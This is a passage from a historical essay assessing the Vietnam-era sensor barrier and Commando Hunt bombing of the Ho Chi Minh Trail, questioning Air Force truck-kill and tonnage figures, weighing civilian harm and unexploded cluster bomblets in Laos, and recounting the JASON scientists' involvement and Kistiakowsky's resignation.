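The best evidence for the sensors comes from a single night during the siege of Khe Sanh, which is about as close to a controlled comparison as the war offers. The sensors detected a North Vietnamese force moving toward a hilltop outpost, and Marine artillery easily broke up the attack. Part of the force had apparently turned off across ground without sensors. It stormed a different position, and the Marines drove it back only after savage fighting.

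How much the sensors contributed to the defense as a whole is less clear. They could show the size of a group to the nearest hundred men, but not the effect of shelling on it. Westmoreland gave most of the credit to the B-52 bombers, which flew 1,463 sorties in defense of the base in March 1968 alone.

In November 1970 a Senate subcommittee held three days of hearings on the "electronic battlefield." Colonel David Lownds, who had commanded the Marines at Khe Sanh, testified that sensors did the work of manned outposts but were no cure-all. He told the senators that a sensor was expendable, "which is something that your son and my son are not." The subcommittee also heard about a trial in South Vietnam that used 56 sensors to detect teams laying mines on roads. Vehicle losses reportedly fell by half in the first month, but a month is a short trial and other changes may have contributed to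 the drop.

This testimony supports the use of sensors around a base or along a guarded road, where the defenders know the ground and have troops or guns close by. It is weak evidence about Laos, where the roads ran for hundreds of miles through jungle and many were unmapped. In 1968, officers assured Deitchman that the sensors at Khe Sanh were working "well beyond expectations," but he reported to John Foster at the Pentagon that the system had done nothing to block supplies bound for the South. He also correctly predicted that it would not stop soldiers on the trail.

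### The Commando Hunt campaigns

After Johnson stopped bombing North Vietnam on November 1, 1968, the Air Force turned to Laos in a series of campaigns called Commando Hunt. The odd-numbered campaigns covered the dry seasons, when the roads were firm and most of the trucks moved. Gilster, an Air Force analyst during the war, compiled the Seventh Air Force's figures for these campaigns in *The Air War in Southeast Asia* (1993).

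| | I (1968–69) | III (1969–70) | V (1970–71) | VII (1971–72) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter and attack sorties a day | 399 | 288 | 263 | 182 |
| Gunship sorties a day | 2 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| B-52 sorties a day | 22 | 23 | 30 | 21 |
| Tons entering Laos | 45,000 | 54,000 | 61,000 | 31,000 |
| Tons reaching South Vietnam or Cambodia | 8,500 | 19,000 | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| Trucks reported destroyed or damaged | 6,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

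Fighter sorties fell by more than half as American forces withdrew, while the reported damage rose until 1971. Gilster attributes the rise to gunships, which were transport planes fitted with night-vision equipment and cannons. He considered them by far the best aircraft for destroying trucks. The rise may also reflect heavier traffic or more generous counting.

The other methods looked less impressive. In Commando Bolt, controllers used the sensors to predict a convoy's position and gave pilots the coordinates to bomb at night. Major General Alton Slay, who ran the Seventh Air Force's operations in 1972, doubted anyone could prove "that we killed a single truck" that way. He also thought poorly of most of the weapons. Bomblets from the CBU-24, the cluster bomb at the center of the scientists' plan, often failed to explode, and those that did rarely killed.

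### The trucks that did not add up

The totals for the four dry seasons add up to 46,000 trucks. A truck was counted when an aircrew reported hitting it, usually at night and over forest, and analysts had little more than a tally of explosions to check the report against. A truck listed as "destroyed or damaged" was not necessarily out of action. Gilster cites statistical estimates that about 60 percent of the trucks reported hit were disabled.

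Even with this discount, the numbers were hard to believe. Intelligence estimates put the North Vietnamese truck fleet in Laos at 2,500 to 3,000 in the 1970–71 season. Sixty percent of the 20,000 trucks claimed that season is 12,000, so North Vietnam would have had to replace the whole fleet at least four times in under seven months. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had run into the same problem earlier. Its computer model used a lower count of losses than the Air Force's, but still showed North Vietnam running out of trucks 14 times in 1969.

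Imports provide another check. CIA (1967) analysts estimated that North Vietnam had 11,000 to 12,000 trucks at the end of 1965 and had since imported about enough to replace its losses. Nalty reports that it acquired fewer than 6,000 a year from 1968 through 1970. Starting with 12,000 trucks and adding at most 18,000 gives 30,000, but the Air Force claimed 36,000 in the first three dry seasons. Crews could have repaired damaged trucks, which American aircraft then hit again, so the claim was not strictly impossible. If 60 percent were really out of action, however, the fleet would have been down to about 8,400 before the imports of 1971:

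12,000 + 18,000 − (0.6 × 36,000) = 8,400

The fleet had apparently grown instead. The CIA's *North Vietnam's Trucks and the War* reports that in October 1971 analysts counted about 6,000 trucks in storage parks in the north of the country, more than ever before, and puts the inventory at about double its level early in the war. CIA analysts discounted the Air Force's claims by as much as 75 percent, and this larger discount fits the growth better. It would mean 9,000 trucks lost and a fleet of up to 21,000. These figures are rough because they leave out losses elsewhere and ordinary wear.

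The CIA credited the bombing with some success. Commenting on claims by William Sullivan, the US ambassador to Laos, its analysts referred to the "inflation known to exist in pilot reporting" but agreed that the strikes had been especially effective that November. Negroponte's *CIA Memorandum on North Vietnamese Trucks* summarized the agency's later view that truck losses in 1971 were more than double those of 1970 and had led Hanoi to import more. Hanoi had ordered 40 percent more trucks from the Soviet Union.

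Nalty suggests that Hanoi may instead have ordered the Soviet trucks to replace losses it expected in the 1972 invasion, although replacing trucks destroyed by the bombing could also have been a motive. Four-fifths of the trucks arrived at least six weeks before the invasion. North Vietnam's total imports also almost tripled in 1971, far too large an increase just to replace what the bombing had destroyed.

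### The missing tons

The Air Force's other main measure was how much of the cargo entering Laos came out at the far end. Over the four dry seasons, 191,000 tons went in and 39,500, about a fifth, came out. Analysts combined southbound truck movements detected by sensors with sightings by aircrews and by ground teams watching the roads. They removed duplicates, converted the remaining truckloads into tons, and added an allowance for pipelines and rivers to the amount entering Laos. Intelligence analysts admitted that the results could be off by a factor of two.

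The method also tended to make the bombing look successful. A truck that left Laos by an unmonitored road was counted going in but not coming out, so its cargo appeared to be missing. C. V. Sturdevant, an Air Force analyst, acknowledged after the 1972 invasion that the sensors had covered only the known roads that trucks could use.

Bombing could account for only part of the missing 151,500 tons. If aircraft really disabled 60 percent of the 46,000 trucks, half of these were carrying a full load of four tons, and all of their cargo was lost, the loss would be about 55,000 tons, a little over a third of the gap. Some of the rest fed the 40,000 to 50,000 people who ran the trail, and some went to North Vietnamese forces fighting in Laos.

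Other estimates of what got through were much higher. Thomas Thayer, who headed the office that analyzed the war for the secretary of defense, believed more than two-thirds of the cargo sent down the trail reached the battlefield. Major General George Keegan, the Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968 and 1969, thought air power could impede perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the enemy's supply effort. Vietnam's official military history later put the losses at about 15 percent. These last two estimates are similar even though Hanoi had reason to understate the damage and Keegan had reason to overstate it.

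Officials in Washington also disagreed about the numbers at the time. In early 1971, North Vietnamese transport units reported that they had met their goals, which the CIA took as a sign that the supply system was succeeding. The DIA disagreed, pointing out that much less was leaving Laos than the year before. According to *Logistics and Force Diversion/Destruction Evidence on South Laos*, both agencies could have been right, since the CIA might have meant supplies entering Laos and the DIA supplies leaving it. *Laotian Logistics and the Intelligence Community*, a memorandum from the files of Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, asked where the DIA got figures that put the flow into South Vietnam and Cambodia at 22 percent of the previous year's. In *Assessment of Military Situation in Indochina*, Smith (1971) told Kissinger that the DIA "pulls numbers out of the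 air."

Even by the Air Force's own figures, the communist forces still got most of what they needed. Military intelligence estimated that they required about 240 tons of supplies a day, but most of this was food they could get in South Vietnam and Cambodia, and only about 35 tons had to come down the trail. In the 1971–72 season, 5,000 tons got through in 151 days, or 33 tons a day. The scientists had recognized in 1966 how hard it would be to stop such a small flow.

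### How the North Vietnamese responded

The scientists had predicted many of the countermeasures, including mine clearing, and hoped tripwires would make it harder. The Air Force later used a mine with long triggers that sprang out like a spider's legs, and Slay thought highly of it. But General Dinh Duc Thieu, who headed North Vietnam's logistics department, said his men could clear an area of mines with grenades, thrown rocks or branches dragged on ropes.

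Thieu also said that his men could tell when a plane was dropping sensors because it dived at a shallower angle and the object fell more slowly than a bomb. They could then look for the sensor and destroy it, avoid it or give it a false signal, perhaps with a recording of truck noises. The scientists had foreseen such tricks, but it is uncertain how often the North Vietnamese used them.

Anti-aircraft guns mattered more, as the scientists had feared. By the height of the campaign, an estimated 600 to 700 guns guarded the trail, and gunners shot down more than 150 aircraft in the four dry seasons. The guns also made the sensors less useful, because in dangerous areas fast jets had to drop them and could not place them precisely. In the last season, missiles drove the gunships away from some of the busiest roads.

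The scientists had expected Hanoi to fall back on porters and bicycles if it lost too many trucks. Instead, the number of trucks in Laos grew from about 600 in 1966 to several times that. The 1966 plan had assumed that losing 27 trucks a day would make the North Vietnamese stop or change their methods. By the Air Force's count, Commando Hunt V hit nearly 100 a day, yet the truck traffic continued. Either the Air Force's claims were far too high or the scientists had badly underestimated the losses Hanoi would accept.

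Drivers worked the same short stretch of road every night until they had memorized it. They learned that fighter-bombers flew home in the late afternoon, around when ground crews changed shifts, and that gunships did not arrive until dark. They ran convoys in between. Engineers hid roads under vines and potted plants and built bridges just below the surface of streams. By the summer of 1971, the network had an estimated 3,500 kilometers of roads fit for trucks, as well as fuel pipelines and rivers that carried cargo in the wet season.

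These alternatives made it difficult to cut the flow by blocking any one route. The CIA's *Evaluation of alternative programs for bombing North Vietnam* (1967) had found so much spare capacity on the roads of southern North Vietnam that almost certainly no bombing program could reduce the flow. Colonel William Skliar, who ran the Seventh Air Force's control center during Commando Hunt V, observed that the Air Force bombed essentially the same choke points in Laos every dry season, so the North Vietnamese knew where to put their repair crews and guns. The scientists' "battle of the barrier" had depended on the Americans changing their methods faster than the North Vietnamese could adapt.

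### The 1972 offensive as a test

The invasion that began on March 30, 1972, surprised the people who had been measuring the traffic. General Clay, who by then commanded the Pacific Air Forces, asked how they had missed so many tanks, trucks and guns. Sturdevant answered that everyone now recognized their estimates "were in error." He thought sensors could have detected such a buildup, but that this would have required many more sensors, better reconnaissance and a larger center, and that the expense and loss of life would have been prohibitive.

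The 1972 Easter Offensive shows that the bombing had not closed the trail. It is weaker evidence of how much got through, because much of the support for the attack in the far north came across the DMZ instead of through Laos. North Vietnam could also have built up supplies during the quieter years before, since communist attacks by fire had fallen from 216 a month in the first Commando Hunt campaign to 88 in the fifth. Gilster's figures suggest a stock of about 7,000 tons by March 1972, even if the Air Force's low estimates were right.

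Gilster also considers the possibility that the bombing worked well enough to push Hanoi into attacking. He estimates that the stock of supplies had been shrinking since 1970, and the North Vietnamese may have invaded before it ran out. But he admits that the truth may never be known. This explanation is hard to test, because a defender of the campaign could interpret an invasion as desperation and so count it, like a quiet season, as evidence that the bombing worked.

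By the end of May, American air power and South Vietnamese troops had contained the offensive. Nalty and Gilster both think bombing the supply lines could make a difference because large conventional battles used up supplies quickly and exposed tanks and trucks to attack. In earlier years, Hanoi could fight less when supplies ran low.

### Higher costs for Hanoi, and for Washington

Defenders of the system seldom argue that it stopped the flow. Momyer believed that the bombing limited how many troops North Vietnam could support in the South, although he conceded that it had not broken the enemy's will. Thayer agreed that there was probably a ceiling on troop numbers, "but it was pretty high." In 2008, Deitchman wrote that the system had not been totally successful but had significantly affected the course of the war and foreshadowed the way American forces fight today. That last claim may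 well be right, but it is irrelevant to whether the system stopped supplies in Laos.

The campaigns forced North Vietnam to keep tens of thousands of people on the trail, along with guns and construction equipment it could have used at home. Many of those people died. Yet the Soviet Union, China and their allies paid for most of the trucks and weapons, and Hanoi found the remaining burden bearable. Gilster criticizes the habit of counting what the bombing cost the enemy while ignoring what it cost the United States, which withdrew partly because the war had become too expensive.

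The surviving figures show that the bombing did not close the trail, and they make the count of 46,000 truck kills very hard to believe. They cannot show how much more fighting there would have been without the bombing, because that depended on what Hanoi would have done with the extra supplies. They also show that the move to Laos was safer for Air Force crews, who lost 541 aircraft in Rolling Thunder and fewer than a third as many in the four dry-season campaigns over the trail.

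## Was the barrier less brutal than the bombing it was meant to replace?

The first humanitarian argument for the barrier is that it would have shifted American bombing from North Vietnam, a country full of towns and villages, to mountains where hardly anyone lived. Deitchman and colleagues called the area they preferred for stopping soldiers "virtually unpopulated." They named a military benefit, that operations in such country would "avoid antagonizing sizable populations," but fewer civilians would also have been at risk.

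The barrier would also have needed far fewer flights. The plan called for about 500 strike sorties a month, while the United States was flying 12,000 against the North. Patrols and mine-laying would have raised the total to about 2,400. At the usual loss rate over Laos at the time, one aircraft per 1,000 sorties, the barrier would have lost two or three aircraft a month, compared with 48 over the North. North Vietnamese gunners would surely have pushed the rate up, but even at the northern rate of four per 1,000, the barrier would have lost only about ten a month.

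McNamara told Johnson in October 1966 that bombing hard enough to shake North Vietnam's political and economic structure would seriously risk war with China and would be unacceptable to Americans and to world opinion. Chinese railway engineers were already working inside North Vietnam to keep a line to the border open, according to the CIA's *The Effectiveness of the Rolling Thunder Program in North Vietnam*, a memorandum of November 1966. A barrier in Laos would have kept American bombs away from these engineers, but Deitchman and colleagues warned at the end of their report that a determined enemy might respond to a successful barrier by expanding the ground war in Laos and operating more openly in Cambodia and even Thailand.

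The barrier might also have helped to start talks. Most officials believed that Hanoi would not negotiate until it could claim that the bombing had stopped unconditionally, and Johnson might have found it easier to stop the bombing if he had another way to limit infiltration. The CIA agreed that Hanoi would insist on a halt first, but pointed out that Washington would lose a source of leverage if it halted the bombing without concessions.

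The barrier could have saved the most lives in South Vietnam. McNamara estimated that more than 60,000 enemy soldiers a year were dying in and after battles there. According to the CIA, South Vietnam also received 57 percent of the bomb tonnage dropped in the region from January through August 1966. If the barrier had reduced the fighting in the Highlands, as the JASON scientists hoped, it could have saved more people than an end to the bombing of the North. But they did not commit themselves to using the barrier's success to reduce the fighting. They wrote that if it worked, the next step might be to press Hanoi to negotiate, to greatly increase military pressure in the Highlands, or both.

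### What would have fallen on Laos

The barrier would have used few aircraft but an enormous number of explosives. The plan's summary called for about 20 million Gravel mines and 10,000 SADEYE cluster bombs a month. Each cluster bomb held about 600 bomblets:

10,000 × 600 = 6 million bomblets a month, or 72 million a year

American aircraft dropped more than 270 million bomblets on all of Laos between 1964 and 1973, according to *Clearing Cluster Munition Remnants 2026*, Mine Action Review's annual survey of countries with unexploded cluster weapons. That averages about 30 million a year. At its design rate, the barrier would have used bomblets more than twice as fast, in a much smaller area. The scientists expected it to use fewer if it worked, because there would be fewer soldiers and trucks to bomb. If Hanoi had kept sending them, the bombing would have continued at the full rate.

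Some people still lived in the barrier zone. Deitchman and colleagues put the population of the region at under 20 people per square mile. The two parts of the barrier covered about 6,000 square kilometers, or 2,300 square miles, so at that density they would have held fewer than 46,000 people. The true number was probably much lower, since many villages were already deserted. The scientists did not explain why people had left. Most of the inhabitants were highlanders, mainly from the Bru people, and some Lao and Tai villagers lived in the valleys around the town of Tchepone.

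The scientists noted that the part of the barrier aimed at soldiers would also work against supply porters, who were usually highlanders, some of them forced into the work. They added that if commanders used porters to clear the mines, porters would probably flee the area and recruitment would become harder. They did not count the porters' deaths as a drawback of the system.

The scientists also chose the mines for military reasons. Only the mines on the roads would become harmless after a day, to protect friendly ground teams. In the valleys, the scientists wanted mines colored to match red clay or dead leaves, which they hoped would last about a month. For later versions, they suggested smaller mines with better camouflage and devices to stop people from moving them. These changes would have made the mines harder for soldiers to clear and for villagers to avoid. The report contains no estimate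 of civilian casualties or plan for clearing the zone after the war.

### Replace the bombing, or add to it?

The barrier could spare people in the North only if the bombing there stopped. Fisher had proposed a barrier to replace the bombing, but Deitchman and colleagues wrote that the barrier "would not necessarily replace current efforts aimed at reducing infiltration and supply" and would most likely be added to them.

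In that sentence, "current efforts" may mean only the raids in Laos, so it does not prove that the scientists never expected the barrier to end the bombing of the North. Their chapter on current air attacks against the supply system describes raids in Laos and a few strikes by B-52 bombers. It does not cover Rolling Thunder, which the scientists examined in a separate report. The wording is still ambiguous, because the introduction lists North Vietnam among the places where American forces were trying to cut the supply flow.

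On either reading, the scientists expected more bombing in Laos. Elsewhere they described the barrier as a "great consolidation and intensification" of what American forces were already doing against infiltration. They never asked in the barrier report for an end to the bombing of the North.

The Pentagon Papers describe the proposal in one place as an alternative to the bombing and in another as an alternative to "further escalation" of it. The second description is much more modest, since it would leave the existing campaign in place, and it is closer to McNamara's October memorandum, which paired the barrier with a ceiling on the bombing. McNamara wanted to remain free to resume the bombing if Johnson later tried a halt and nothing came of it.

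McNamara wrote that if Johnson stopped only the raids around Hanoi and Haiphong, those aircraft could concentrate on the infiltration routes in southern North Vietnam, Laos and South Vietnam. One advantage was that this would "reduce the international heat on the US." Foreign governments objected most to raids near the big cities, so moving the raids might ease the diplomatic problem even if the number of bombs stayed the same.

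Deitchman's hope that a barrier would ease the pressure to bomb the North was also modest. Several people involved hoped the barrier would eventually replace Rolling Thunder, but the proposal that reached Johnson was for both at once. For the people of Laos and North Vietnam, the combination was worse than the bombing alone, unless the barrier shortened the war.

### Counting the dead

The best contemporary estimate of casualties in the North comes from the CIA memorandum of November 1966. The CIA estimated 16,000 to 21,000 casualties in the first nine months of that year, including 11,000 to 16,000 civilians, and assumed that half had died. Its tentative figure for 1965 and 1966 together was 25,000 to 35,000. It warned that the margin of error was unknown and could be large.

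Most of the estimate came from multiplying the number of sorties by a civilian casualty rate. Nearly all the sorties were armed reconnaissance, in which pilots flew along roads and rivers and attacked whatever traffic they found. Two earlier studies had suggested that each sortie killed or wounded 0.17 to 0.25 civilians on average. For about 57,000 sorties, this gave roughly 10,000 to 15,000 civilian casualties. Analysts added about 1,000 for raids on fixed targets such as bridges and fuel depots. To estimate military casualties, they assumed one for each truck or boat that pilots reported hitting, then halved the result because civilians operated many of the vehicles. Since pilots tended to exaggerate such hits, the military figure may be too high.

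Hanoi's own statements were little help in estimating casualties from the bombing. In September 1965, Egyptian journalists reportedly heard that the bombing had killed 40,000 people, which the CIA considered far too high. In May 1966, the Hanoi Red Cross cited only 239 civilian casualties since the end of January, though it implied many more. North Vietnam could gain sympathy abroad by publishing large numbers, but it risked damaging morale at home.

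Almost two-thirds of the armed reconnaissance sorties went to the southern panhandle of North Vietnam. So by 1966 Rolling Thunder was largely a campaign against traffic heading south, as the barrier would be, but in a more populated area. This supports the argument for moving the attacks to the mountains.

The CIA's ratios allow a rough comparison. At 12,000 sorties a month, they imply 2,000 to 3,000 civilian casualties a month in the North, including 1,000 to 1,500 deaths. The barrier was meant to kill about 30 percent of 7,000 soldiers a month, or about 2,100, not counting porters and truck crews. It might therefore have killed more people than the bombing it was supposed to replace, although most of them would have been soldiers. If Hanoi had kept sending men despite such losses, the killing would have continued.

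Given these figures, someone who considers civilian deaths much worse than the deaths of soldiers could still prefer the barrier. That judgment depends on the bombing of the North stopping and on the zone being nearly as empty as the scientists believed. It also leaves out what the weapons would do to people who returned after the war.

### After the bombing moved

American aircraft were bombing Laos heavily before the barrier existed. The CIA counted about 11,000 attack sorties there in 1965 and 38,000 in the first nine months of 1966. Around 30 percent of the 1966 sorties went to northern Laos, away from the trail.

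The bomb tonnages dropped on Laos and North Vietnam tended to move in opposite directions. In January 1966, when Johnson paused the bombing of the North for most of the month, aircraft dropped 13,918 tons on Laos and 273 on the North. In August they dropped 1,435 tons on Laos and 17,333 on the North. Weather explains part of the change, because heavy summer rain reduced both truck traffic and bombing in Laos. Still, it was clear well before 1968 that aircraft not bombing the North could bomb Laos instead.

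Monthly sorties over southern Laos rose from about 4,700 in October 1968 to 12,800 in November, after Johnson ended the bombing of the North. The dry season was beginning, so some increase was likely anyway, but the halt had also freed hundreds of aircraft.

The war came closest to testing the exchange that Fisher and others had wanted when the bombing of the North had largely stopped and a sensor system was operating in Laos. The result looked very little like the 1966 plan. The scientists had designed a system that needed about 15 strikes a day, but during the first Commando Hunt campaign, American aircraft flew more than 400 attack sorties a day over the trail. With so many spare aircraft available, the barrier could no longer be defended as a smaller and more selective use of air power.

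There is no estimate of civilian deaths along the trail comparable to the CIA's for the North. The Air Force claimed that its bombing killed 20,723 enemy personnel there during the first Commando Hunt campaign, or about 4,000 a month. That number rests on too many assumptions to be reliable, and it does not distinguish soldiers from the trail's Laotian laborers.

### What remains in the ground

Mine Action Review reports that by the end of 2025, surveyors had confirmed cluster bomblets across about 2,540 square kilometers of Laos. The government's report, Lao PDR (2026), gives a total of 2,556 and says that unexploded weapons of all kinds affect up to a third of the country. Nobody knows how many bomblets failed to explode, but the Lao government thinks as many as 30 percent may have, which would have left about 80 million in the ground. At that rate, the barrier as designed would have added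 1.8 million unexploded bomblets a month.

Unexploded weapons are still killing people in Laos. In 2025, 15 accidents killed six people and injured 19, according to The Laotian Times' *Six Killed in UXO Accidents During 2025 as Clearance Operations Continue* (2026). Clearance teams destroyed 1,388 cluster munitions in a few months on a coffee plantation in the southern province of Champasak. Norwegian People's Aid's *Lao PDR Factsheet 2026* (2026) gives a national total of at least 50,000 casualties since the war, 30,000 of them fatal, although the count may include people hurt during the war.

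Teams cleared about 69 square kilometers in 2025, while surveyors identified another 177 that needed clearing. At that pace, clearing the known area would take about 37 years, even if surveyors found no more. The United States paid for an estimated 71 percent of humanitarian clearance that year, but its order to stop work in January interrupted some of the most productive months.

Most of the confirmed contamination is unrelated to the barrier. Sixty percent of the contaminated area is in Xiengkhouang, a northern province far from the trail. The six southern provinces that the trail passed through or near account for about 913 square kilometers, or 36 percent. Savannakhet and Khammouane, which contain most of the ground the scientists chose in Laos, account for 460 square kilometers, or 18 percent.

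These shares could change in either direction. Surveyors have finished checking villages in five of the southern provinces but not in Xiengkhouang, so the north's share may grow. However, Lao PDR notes that surveys concentrate on places where people live and that large areas of mountain and forest remain contaminated. Much of the trail ran through such terrain, so the figures for the south may be too low.

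Even in Savannakhet, an unexploded bomblet cannot easily be connected to the barrier. Weapons specialists began examining several American types there in October 2025, including the BLU-26, the one in the scientists' plan, according to UNDP's *Technical Assessment of Submunitions in Lao PDR*. But a BLU-26 could have come from a strike that the sensors prompted, an attack on an anti-aircraft gun, or a raid that pilots would have flown anyway. The 18 percent is therefore closer to an upper limit on the barrier's share of the confirmed area than an estimate of it, and it excludes sensor-guided strikes farther south.

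The scientists did not start the bombing of Laos or invent the cluster bomb. Johnson's bombing halt in the North contributed more than their plan did to the increase in bombing in Laos in 1968. But they had recommended using cluster bombs at about ten times the existing rate of production, in an area where they knew people lived. They are responsible for that recommendation regardless of how many of the bomblets now in the ground came from the barrier.

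## What did the scientists do once the plan was out of their hands?

Several of the scientists kept working on the barrier after McNamara handed it to General Starbird in September 1966. McNamara told Starbird to use a group of outside advisers and named George Kistiakowsky as one of them. Drawing on Kistiakowsky's papers, Bridger (2011) recounts in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* that Kistiakowsky almost refused. He opposed the war policy and expected that he would not be free to criticize it in public if he took the post. He telephoned McNamara and asked whether they agreed that the barrier should help de-escalate the war and make the bombing of the North unnecessary. McNamara assured him that if the barrier succeeded, he would try to use it to stop the bombing. Kistiakowsky then recruited other scientists from the summer study.

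The record of that call is a note Kistiakowsky wrote in June 1968. By then he had quit and had reason to stress the promise. Even in his version, the promise depended on the barrier working.

### The advisory committee

Nine advisers were due to meet McNamara on November 9, 1967. Six belonged to JASON: Murray Gell-Mann, Henry Kendall, Harold Lewis, Fredrik Zachariasen, David Caldwell and the IBM physicist Richard Garwin. The others were Kistiakowsky, Jack Ruina of MIT and Leonard Sheingold of the electronics company Sylvania. Ann Finkbeiner's history *The Jasons*, as quoted on the blog bfeldman68 (2008), gives a different list, which includes Marvin Goldberger, Val Fitch, Charles Townes, William Nierenberg and the geophysicist Gordon MacDonald, but not Gell-Mann or Zachariasen. Both lists may be accurate, since Finkbeiner allowed for "probably others" and the November list covers only one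 meeting.

The committee had its clearest influence on equipment. In May 1967, for example, Fitch and Leon Lederman proposed a pencil-shaped mine with fins that would bury itself in the trail and leave only a plunger above the surface. But Starbird's well-funded organization soon brought in engineers from military laboratories and defense contractors. Bridger describes the JASON physicists as increasingly peripheral to this new community.

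The committee had much less say over how the military used the equipment. Westmoreland told Starbird that he welcomed new devices but thought it unwise to involve scientists deeply in their tactical use. John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief, gave Westmoreland his own science adviser, the UCLA chemist William McMillan. McMillan shared a house with the general in Vietnam and sympathized with his wish for heavier bombing, but in March 1967 he reported that the air campaign against infiltration was "simply not very effective."

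Kistiakowsky kept pressing for a political use of the barrier. In a July 1967 memo, he argued that it could give Hanoi a face-saving way to reduce infiltration if Washington sharply cut the bombing at the same time. Since the first version might not work well, he hoped that merely describing it would deter the North Vietnamese. Officials would therefore have to sound confident in the barrier before anyone knew whether it worked. This was a strange proposal from a scientist whose group had criticized the planners of Rolling Thunder for unfounded optimism. It also conflicted with the project's secrecy. That fall, Secretary of State Dean Rusk warned that the system's effectiveness would depend largely on the enemy not knowing how it worked.

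JASON studied the barrier again in the summer of 1967 and advised that it would have a political effect only if the bombing of the North stopped soon after the barrier began operating. McNamara answered that the barrier had to be proven militarily first. On September 11 he warned President Johnson that high expectations might "create clamor to substitute" it for other military measures. He did not mention the bombing, and he may have been trying to protect the project from the Joint Chiefs, but Kistiakowsky had taken the job in order to replace the bombing.

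McNamara also asked the scientists for another assessment of the bombing. Bridger interprets this request as a way to put Kistiakowsky off.

### The December 1967 bombing study

JASON brought back many of those who had worked on the 1966 study, and they submitted a four-volume report in mid-December 1967. They judged the bombing against three aims that McNamara had restated in August: to reduce the flow of men and supplies or make it more costly, to raise morale in South Vietnam, and to show Hanoi's leaders that they would suffer for continuing the war. They also looked for a better way to use the aircraft.

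On the first aim, the scientists wrote that as of October 1967 the bombing had had "no measurable effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South. They dropped two qualifications they had made in 1966, when they wrote "no measurable direct effect" and limited the claim to operations at their then-current level.

The scientists had more evidence this time. According to the excerpts in *The Air War in North Vietnam*, more than 86,000 men had gone south in 1966, or about 7,200 a month. Hanoi had also equipped its forces there with modern rifles that needed imported ammunition, which suggested it trusted its supply lines. The scientists thought that conditions in the South, such as how many troops the local organization could support, limited the size of the communist forces more than the bombing did. They concluded that the flow reflected Hanoi's intentions rather than its capacity.

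The bombing had also become much heavier, and measurable damage had grown from about $86 million in mid-July 1966 to more than $370 million. Supporters of the bombing had blamed its poor results on Washington's target restrictions, but by October 1967 aircraft had struck virtually every target of even remote significance, apart from a few in Hanoi and Haiphong. The scientists could now examine the results of much of the escalation, which they could only predict in 1966.

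North Vietnam had diverted 300,000 to 600,000 people, many of them part-time, to dealing with the raids. But its allies had sent almost $600 million in economic aid and another $1 billion in military aid since the bombing began:

(600 + 1,000) ÷ 370 = 4.3

The aid was worth more than four times the physical damage. The scientists concluded that North Vietnam was a stronger military power than before the bombing and that its transport system was harder to disrupt. The dollar comparison excludes deaths and hardship, but the scientists were assessing Hanoi's capacity to fight.

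They found that the bombing had largely achieved its second aim, which was to raise morale in South Vietnam. Morale had risen when the bombing began and after each major escalation, but the effect always wore off.

The evidence on Hanoi's will was thinner. The scientists saw no sign that the bombing had weakened the leaders' determination. They noted no reports of marked increases in draft dodging or absenteeism. The government was also still sending thousands of young people abroad to study, and the scientists took this as a sign that it was confident about the outcome. But outsiders had few ways to observe discontent in a closed country at war, so the lack of reports was weak evidence.

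The scientists then compared nine other bombing strategies, including mining the ports and attacking the dikes. Some would have destroyed more or disrupted transport more effectively, but none could have cut the flow to near the minimum needed for the war in the South. The scientists wrote that they were "unable to devise a bombing campaign in the North" that would reduce the number of soldiers infiltrating. The Pentagon historians considered the report probably the most categorical rejection of the bombing by any official or semi-official group.

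Admiral Sharp's own summary of 1967 supports part of the finding. He reported that air attacks had destroyed or damaged 5,261 motor vehicles but admitted that North Vietnam's transport inventories were about as large as they had been at the start of the year. He still considered the campaign worthwhile because it made the war costly for Hanoi. The scientists did not deny the costs, but they thought Hanoi could bear them, largely because other governments were paying.

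Paul Warnke, McNaughton's successor, asked the scientists to correct errors of logic in parts of the report. He sent the final version to McNamara on January 3, 1968, with copies to Rusk, the Joint Chiefs and Sharp, and noted that the CIA had recently reached similar conclusions. He argued that the report, together with a Pentagon study called SEACABIN, showed that even a long bombing pause would not add appreciably to the enemy's strength in the South. SEACABIN was weak support for that claim, because it said a halt would let Hanoi substantially increase the flow of men and supplies.

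By then McNamara was leaving office, and few people had access to the report. *The Air War in North Vietnam* credits these studies with providing the analytical basis for Johnson's partial bombing halt in March. But the Tet Offensive began four weeks after Warnke's memo and led to a review of the entire war, so the studies' effect is hard to isolate.

### Kistiakowsky resigns

While that report was being written, the barrier committee was discussing whether to quit. In a June 1968 letter, Zachariasen reminded Kistiakowsky that nearly all the members had feared the barrier would become another step in the escalation. Several wanted to resign together. Kistiakowsky and Kendall opposed this. Kistiakowsky insisted that each member decide for himself, but he agreed to warn McNamara that the whole committee might leave.

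McNamara was Kistiakowsky's only channel for giving advice on policy. On December 11, after learning that McNamara was leaving, Kistiakowsky wrote to him that most of the committee's members planned to resign quietly. He announced his own resignation to the committee on January 13, 1968, and again refused to lead a joint resignation. Zachariasen at first wanted to follow him, but when the others met, very few wanted to leave at once. Johnson's announcement in March that he would not run again settled the matter in favor of staying, because it raised the possibility of a real change in policy.

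Kistiakowsky later described his departure as "tactless." In a 1971 interview with the journalist Elinor Langer (Langer, in *Presidential Advisors*), he said that instead of pleading illness or family business, he had written that he vehemently opposed the Vietnam policy and could not be even a minor party to it.

He was much more discreet in public. Bridger found that he sent a carefully worded letter to about 100 acquaintances, hinting at his resignation, but did not publish it because he hoped to advise a presidential candidate, probably Nelson Rockefeller. He assured a colleague he had not become a "peacenik" and kept his posts advising the White House and the government's arms control agency. The journal *Science* reported the resignation in March over his objections. The Harvard Crimson's *When Will Intellectuals Become Activists?* reports that he would discuss it only in philosophical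 terms, as a question of love of country and moral standards.

About 70 people wrote to support him, and one sent an angry denunciation. Many of the supporters explained why they were keeping their own advisory posts. Caldwell thought he would have as little effect outside the government as inside it. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist, had wondered where he could be more helpful and decided that neither choice looked "too promising."

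### Staying on

In February 1968, the month after Kistiakowsky resigned, Garwin, Kendall and others went to Southeast Asia to help put the sensors into use. Kendall recalled that Johnson was said to be upset when The New York Times reported the trip (Aaserud 1986, *Henry Kendall*).

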